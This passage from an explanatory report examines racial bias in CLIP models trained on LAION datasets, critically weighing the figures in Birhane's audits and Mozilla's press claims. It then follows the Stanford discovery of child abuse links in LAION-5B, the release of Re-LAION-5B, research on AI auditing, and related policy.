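With the larger dataset, "criminal" labels became much more common in the large model and less common for almost every group in the two smaller ones. Birhane and colleagues write in the abstract that the probability of a "criminal" label in the large model rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men, and they give falls of 20% and 47% for the smaller models. All four figures are percentage points, and both falls come from ViT-B-32 alone. The large model's rate for Black men rose more than sixfold.

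In the large model, the "criminal" label mostly replaced another offensive label, "suspicious person". For Black men, "criminal" rose by 63 percentage points in the paper's breakdown by label, while "suspicious person" fell by 65 and "human being" rose by 1. (The 63 differs slightly from the table, probably because the table averages two saved versions of the model.) The model trained on LAION-400M therefore already labeled at least 79% of Black men "criminal" or "suspicious person".

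The preprint emphasises that the share of all portraits this model labelled "human being" halved, from 18.6% to 9.4%, while its accuracy on ImageNet rose by only 1.5 percentage points. White women account for more of that decline than any other group. Their "human being" rate fell by 56 points, while the rate fell by 41 for Latina women and rose by 50 for Asian men.

The most consistent result is that all three models labelled Black men as criminals more often than white men, whichever dataset they were trained on. Whether more data made this disparity worse depends on the measure. In the large model, the gap between Black and white men grew from 4 percentage points to 16, but the ratio fell from 1.5 to 1.3. In ViT-B-32, "criminal" labels became less common for both groups, yet the gap grew from 10 points to 46 and the ratio from 1.1 to 2.4.

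### How far the model results hold

The 14 models tested in the paper are saved versions, or checkpoints, of five architectures, and some differ only by one extra pass through the training data. Only three of the architectures have versions trained on both datasets, so the test of dataset size consists of only three comparisons, one of which involves a large model.

The percentages for the smaller models trained on LAION-400M also appear to include the two architectures that have no LAION-2B-en version, while the breakdown by label seems to exclude them. In that breakdown, the "criminal" rate for Black men in ViT-B-16 falls by 31 points instead of 40, and the rate for Black women rises by 10 points instead of falling by 11.

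The training runs also differed in length. Judging by the checkpoint names, the models trained on LAION-2B-en processed at least 32 billion examples, while those trained on LAION-400M processed about 13 billion. The change in LAION's similarity threshold also affects the comparison.

Birhane and colleagues write that the models' brittleness "certainly allows for trivially flipping the results to favor another narrative", for example by changing the labels, the wording of the sentence or the architecture. Replacing "human being" with a synonym might be enough. They add that batch size and the number of training passes, which they couldn't control, probably influenced the results. They defend their work by saying that they used standard settings and OpenAI's own labels, and still found harmful results with a very easy set of photographs.

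This is a good answer to the suspicion that they picked settings to get a bad result. It also supports a warning that CLIP models can produce racist classifications under ordinary conditions. It doesn't support the general claim in their conclusion that the labelling of Black and Latino men as criminals gets worse as datasets grow, because two of their three comparisons showed the opposite.

Some of the smaller findings rest on very few portraits. According to the abstract, more data made the models less likely to label people as apes. The breakdown by label shows a decrease of three portraits for ViT-B-32 and no change for the other two models. In another experiment, the team replaced the eight labels with combinations of race and gender. The large model misclassified 7 of the 56 Latina women as Asian women when trained on LAION-400M and 10 when trained on LAION-2B-en. For Latino men, the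 number rose from 4 to 6 out of 52.

### Mozilla's press statements

Mozilla publicised both rounds of research with fewer qualifications than the papers included. In its statement on the preprint, the Mozilla Foundation (2023) said the larger dataset had "12% more instances" of hateful content. The rate of hateful content rose by 12% or more, but the estimated number of instances rose about 6.5-fold, mostly because the dataset was so much bigger.

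Mozilla also said that the "larger model" was twice as likely to associate faces with offensive labels. But the two models were the same size and differed in their training, and the share of portraits with an offensive label rose only from 81% to 91%, while the share labelled "human being" halved. Mozilla was right that "criminal" labels roughly doubled for Black women and rose about fivefold for Black men, but these figures came only from ViT-L-14. The team had put results for other architectures online without discussing them in the preprint. In the same statement, Birhane said that "Scale only degrades the datasets further", a much broader claim than one comparison of two datasets can support.

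A year later, the paper's abstract included the smaller models' results, but the Mozilla Foundation (2024) still left them out. It wrote in its headline that the larger the training dataset, the more likely a model is to classify people of colour as criminals. The text correctly attributed the 65% and 69% to the large models but did not mention that the rates had fallen in the smaller ones.

### Tests by other researchers

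Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) ran the closest independent test in *Data Matters Most*. They compared OpenCLIP models trained on the same two LAION datasets, testing them with different captions and two other collections of photographs. FairFace has portraits balanced by race and gender, and PATA shows people in settings such as offices and laboratories. They measured how often each model chose a crime-related label and how much that rate differed across racial groups, using the average relative gap between pairs of groups. Rates of 12% and 8%, for example, would give a gap of 0.5.

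| Model and photographs | Crime labels, 400M → 2B | Racial gap, 400M → 2B |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, FairFace | 6% → 5% | 1.64 → 1.30 |
| ViT-L-14, FairFace | 3% → 3% | 2.76 → 4.02 |
| ViT-B-32, PATA | 8% → 7% | 0.69 → 1.34 |
| ViT-L-14, PATA | 8% → 7% | 2.18 → 4.64 |

Crime labels didn't become more common with the larger dataset, even in the large model. They were also far less common than in Birhane's test, which suggests that the choice of captions and photographs matters a great deal. But the racial gap widened in three of the four comparisons, including both with the large model. This partly supports the concern about inequality, although relative gaps can swing widely when rates are this low. Al Sahili and colleagues write that every measure of bias got worse with the larger dataset, which their own results contradict.

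Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, studied a much larger set of 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They tested whether each model placed names or pictures of one social group closer to pleasant words and images than those of another. They used a regression to separate the effects of dataset size, choice of dataset, model size and architecture. The choice of dataset had the largest effect, and dataset size had no significant effect.

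This is the strongest evidence against a general rule that more data means more bias. But it measures pleasantness, so it doesn't directly test the "criminal" finding, and a small effect of dataset size could have gone undetected. Ghate and colleagues also found more bias in models trained on datasets that had been filtered to improve performance, especially when a neural network did the filtering. So raising LAION's similarity threshold wouldn't necessarily make the resulting models fairer.

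In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) examined how bias gets from the data into the models. They searched about 376 million LAION-400M images for people, then used automatic classifiers to label apparent gender and race in about 200 million cropped regions from 108 million of those images. Men and people who appeared Black or Middle Eastern were disproportionately associated with crime-related content. The researchers could predict 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion from how often men and women appeared alongside particular terms in the data. The race labels are less certain, since two human annotators agreed only moderately on them. The study covers just one dataset, so it can't test the effect of size, but it supports the premise behind Birhane's audits that the contents of a training dataset shape the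 biases of the models trained on it.

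## How dataset makers and governments responded, 2021 to 2026

LAION improved its content tags after the 2021 audit of LAION-400M and credited Birhane and her co-authors with prompting the change. But it kept its datasets online until December 2023, when a Stanford University researcher found links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B.

### What LAION changed after the 2021 audit

Schuhmann and colleagues published their paper on LAION-400M a month after the audit and did not cite it. On LAION's web page about the dataset, Schuhmann warns that it is "non-curated" and unsuitable for real-world products. LAION edited this page after first posting it in August 2021, so the warning could be older or newer than the audit.

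The changes are clearer in LAION-5B. Beaumont (2022) announced the dataset on 31 March 2022 with two new scores for every image, which estimate the probability that it is unsafe and the probability that it has a watermark. The safety score came from a classifier that LAION had trained for the purpose. It replaced the three tags in LAION-400M, so users could choose how strictly to filter.

The new classifier correctly classified 96% of 3,000 hand-labelled test images, and it rated about 3% of LAION-5B, or roughly 175 million images, as unsafe. At this scale, even a classifier that missed one unsafe image in twenty would leave millions unflagged. Beaumont acknowledged that harmful content could get through, but wrote that the tags removed "almost all the unsafe results" from LAION's search page.

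Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues wrote in their paper *LAION-5B* (2022) that several groups had investigated problems in LAION-400M, and gave the 2021 audit as their example. They said these findings had motivated the better tagging and the watermark filter. This is more convincing for the tagging than for the filter, because Beaumont had given a practical reason for the watermark scores, which was that watermarked images cause trouble when people train image generators. In the paper's datasheet, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, they credit Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe with having "opened the discussion" on the dataset's limitations.

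LAION did not adopt everything the auditors wanted. It tagged offensive images instead of removing them, so that researchers could study them. It also kept using CLIP to select image-text pairs, while conceding that the dataset would inherit CLIP's flaws. LAION strongly advised against using LAION-5B in finished products, but its licence allows commercial use of the links and captions, although the auditors had wanted a research-only licence.

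Companies were therefore free to ignore the advice, and Knowing Machines, a research project on training data, says they largely did. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two popular image generators, were both trained partly on LAION-5B. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had sponsored the dataset.

Google was more cautious with its image generator Imagen. According to the Stanford report, quoted in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), Imagen's developers found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in LAION-400M and judged it unfit for public use. Google told 404 Media that it had used the dataset only for a first research version, which it never released. These problems closely resemble the findings of the 2021 audit, so the developers may have drawn on the audit.

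### The Stanford report, December 2023

David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began his investigation after a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard, who had found a LAION-5B entry with a Spanish caption that appeared to describe child exploitation. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that the first sample he checked contained no known abuse images. But it led him to develop a method for searching more widely, starting in about September 2023.

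US law bars most researchers from looking for or viewing CSAM, so Thiel's team had to search without opening the pictures.

1. They started with images that LAION's own classifier had rated as most likely to be unsafe. They sent the web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces each picture to a digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images.
2. They passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images and could confirm what they showed.
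3. They used confirmed matches to find similar images in the dataset, relying on the lists of numbers into which CLIP had converted each picture. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which they also sent to PhotoDNA.
4. They ran images that PhotoDNA did not recognise through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to look for abuse images that nobody had catalogued. The Canadian centre checked the most suspicious ones.
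5. They compared exact fingerprints in LAION's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, published on 20 December 2023, Thiel reported that his team had found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM. Outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. The true number is probably higher, because about 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked. Thiel guessed that it could be two to five times the number they found.

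LAION took down LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December, the day before the Stanford report came out. In its statement, LAION (2023) said it was responding to press reports about the research and did not mention Birhane's audits.

Birhane's work may still have helped Thiel indirectly. Salvaggio (2024) wrote in Tech Policy Press that Thiel built on "crucial prior work" by researchers including Birhane. Thiel told Hendrix that LAION's safety scores had been "definitely helpful", and LAION had said it improved those scores in response to findings such as those of the 2021 audit. But Birhane and her co-authors had studied pornography, slurs and hateful captions, and Thiel called the earlier evidence of CSAM "anecdotal".

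Taking down the datasets didn't affect models that people had already trained. Thiel thought most of the harm came from these models, especially Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the thousands of versions users had built from it. At the end of December, he didn't know of any that had been withdrawn.

### The return as Re-LAION-5B, August 2024

On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version of the dataset called Re-LAION-5B. It had compared its records with lists of fingerprints from Thiel, the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove abuse images from the web. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. (The three sources produced 2,861 matches between them, so some links must have been on more than one list.)

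If LAION had removed only those links, anyone with a copy of the old dataset could have compared it with the new one and obtained a list of links to abuse images. Thiel had worried about this too. LAION therefore removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time, which hides the dangerous links among mostly harmless ones.

It offers two versions. The research version leaves out about 65 million entries that had a safety score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the text. The "research-safe" version leaves out about 176 million in total, including most images that scored above 0.45. Users of either version have to give their affiliation and agree to use it for research.

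LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, and says the figure refutes claims that there were many thousands. But it is an upper bound only for images on the lists. Fingerprint matching can't find an abuse image that nobody has catalogued, and the lists from the two child-protection organisations used exact fingerprints, which stop matching if anyone resizes or re-saves the file. Thiel's higher estimate could therefore still be right about the original dataset. The much larger removal of high-scoring images probably caught some of what the lists missed.

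LAION also removed 399 links to photos of children that Human Rights Watch had reported, although it said only some contained private information. Human Rights Watch had found photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children after reviewing less than 0.0001% of the dataset, so the dataset probably contains many more.

The clean-up did much less about hateful text, the subject of Birhane's 2023 audit. The research-safe version relies mainly on the same image score. Its cut-off is close to the one that missed most of the hateful captions in that audit, so most of those captions are probably still in Re-LAION-5B.

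### The argument over notice and openness

LAION complained that Stanford had not warned it. It says it learned of the report from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. Gizmodo reports that LAION took the data offline after receiving an embargoed copy. Both accounts could be true if a journalist supplied the copy.

The complaint has some merit, because LAION could have stopped distributing the links sooner if it had been told earlier. But LAION could not take down the pictures themselves. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported the links to the American and Canadian child-protection centres, and the pictures were already being removed when the report came out.

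LAION had also received earlier warnings. Its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in a public chat in 2021 that LAION had tried to remove illegal images but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022, someone alerted Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, to an entry that appeared to concern paedophilia. According to 404 Media, a LAION-5B engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and that they had removed it.

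LAION argues that publishing datasets is safer because anyone can then inspect them and report problems. It also says that researchers can't reproduce studies of models whose makers keep the training data secret. The auditors largely agree that openness helps inspection. Birhane and her co-authors praised LAION's openness in 2021, and both Thiel and Human Rights Watch say their investigations were possible only because the dataset was open.

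Thiel and LAION disagree about how much checking should happen before release. Thiel argues that dataset makers can no longer collect data in this way and should have had better safeguards from the start. He believes LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image if it had consulted a child-safety organisation. LAION now concedes much of his point by recommending that other dataset makers use fingerprint lists from such organisations.

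Openness can also put a dataset maker at a disadvantage, since critics can find faults in its data but not in a competitor's secret data. Thiel expected other image generators to have the same problem to varying degrees. He noted that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had better safeguards but that their makers had disclosed less about their training data.

### Audits of later datasets

Other researchers have since audited DataComp CommonPool, another large collection of image-text pairs from Common Crawl. Its makers used several classifiers to discard images or text that appeared explicit, whereas LAION had mostly tagged such images and left them in.

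*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examines the effects of filtering CommonPool with CLIP, as LAION did with its own data. The researchers compared the image-text pairs that CLIP kept with those it rejected and found that it excluded material about some groups, including LGBTQ+ people and older women, at higher rates. The 2021 audit tested the threshold but did not have this kind of evidence.

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) drew on earlier audits of web-scraped datasets and looked for names and faces in CommonPool. The researchers downloaded the dataset in April 2025 with the default settings, so they saw what an ordinary user would get. They found a significant amount of identifying information, even though the dataset's makers had tried to remove it. They also related their findings to privacy laws such as California's, but noted that information about a person isn't always "personal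 data" in the legal sense.

### When audits lead to change

Birhane studied the effects of audits more generally in *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), written with Steed, fellow Mozilla researcher Inioluwa Deborah Raji and two others. *AI auditing* defines an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, done to hold someone accountable. A fairness study that lacks either the target or the aim doesn't count.

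Birhane and her colleagues collected 341 academic audits from 2018 to 2022, mostly from computing conferences. They also looked at examples from journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultants. They concluded that only some audits lead to results such as a product recall, a change in company policy or a new regulation.

Outside auditors often can't get the information they need and have little legal protection if a company retaliates. Few companies disclose their training data, so auditors examine open datasets and try to generalise to the rest of the industry. Birhane's LAION audits have the same limitation.

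*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) summarises two further conclusions. Auditors need to decide what problem they are addressing and what they want to achieve, as well as how to measure it. Powerful organisations can use audits to look accountable when they are not, a practice known as audit-washing.

The same summary says that audits outside academia often lead to significant sanctions, such as the UK data protection regulator's fine against TikTok over its use of children's data. But Birhane and colleagues searched systematically only for academic audits and picked illustrative cases from the other fields, so they can't compare success rates. Academics also have to persuade someone else to act, because they can't impose fines themselves as a regulator can.

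LAION's different reactions to Birhane and Thiel fit this pattern fairly well. Birhane and her co-authors objected mainly on ethical grounds, and LAION could respond with better tags and warnings. Thiel found material that is illegal to possess, had child-protection organisations confirm it, and got immediate press coverage. But datasets are sometimes withdrawn without a legal violation, as Tiny Images was.

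### Advisory posts and new rules

Birhane has advised governments as a member of the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body and Ireland's AI Advisory Council. Research Ireland, the national research funder, describes her as a current member of the Irish council. The AI Accountability Lab writes on its *People* page that she "served" on both, so she may have since left.

These appointments gave her a chance to influence policy, but they don't show that either body adopted her recommendations. Showing that would take more direct evidence, such as an official document that cites one of the audits as a reason for a rule.

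Some rules resemble what she and her co-authors have recommended. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for possible biases. It also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This summary loosely resembles the "audit card" that Prabhu and Birhane proposed in 2020.

The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because copyright holders and many other researchers wanted companies to disclose more about their data. The summary that companies must publish also gives auditors much less than they need. Birhane's team had to read individual captions and Thiel's had to check individual links, which a summary doesn't allow.

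Two members of the US Congress, Anna Eshoo and Don Beyer, proposed an AI Foundation Model Transparency Act a couple of days after the Stanford report came out. They had probably been drafting it for some time, so the report may not have prompted it. Thiel told Hendrix that he hadn't studied the bill but agreed that lawmakers should focus on transparency.

### Birhane's work after the fellowship

Birhane stayed on at Mozilla as Senior Advisor in AI Accountability. A profile by Africa in the World lists this role and an adjunct post at Trinity College Dublin. On 28 November 2024, she launched the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity, within the ADAPT Research Ireland Centre.

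Trinity College Dublin said the lab would audit models and training datasets and study whether companies were gaining too much control over regulation. The MacArthur Foundation says the lab's work also includes "dismantling harmful technologies", which is a more openly activist aim than measuring what a dataset contains. The lab has a grant from the European AI & Society Fund to develop an auditing method that puts the interests of marginalised people first and combines computational tests with theories of justice and existing regulations.

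Much of the lab's recent research is about companies and products. In May 2026, it published a study with researchers in the United States, Scotland and the Netherlands on how large AI companies influence regulation and public debate. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026), the team identified 27 patterns of influence from academic literature and media reports. This method can show which tactics people have described but can't measure how well they work.

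The AI Accountability Lab has also released *Playing Games with My Heart*, a 2026 preprint in which Maribeth Rauh, Birhane and seven colleagues evaluated how AI companion apps attract users and keep them coming back. The lab says this could lead to emotional dependence and psychological harm, and is looking at how policy could address it.
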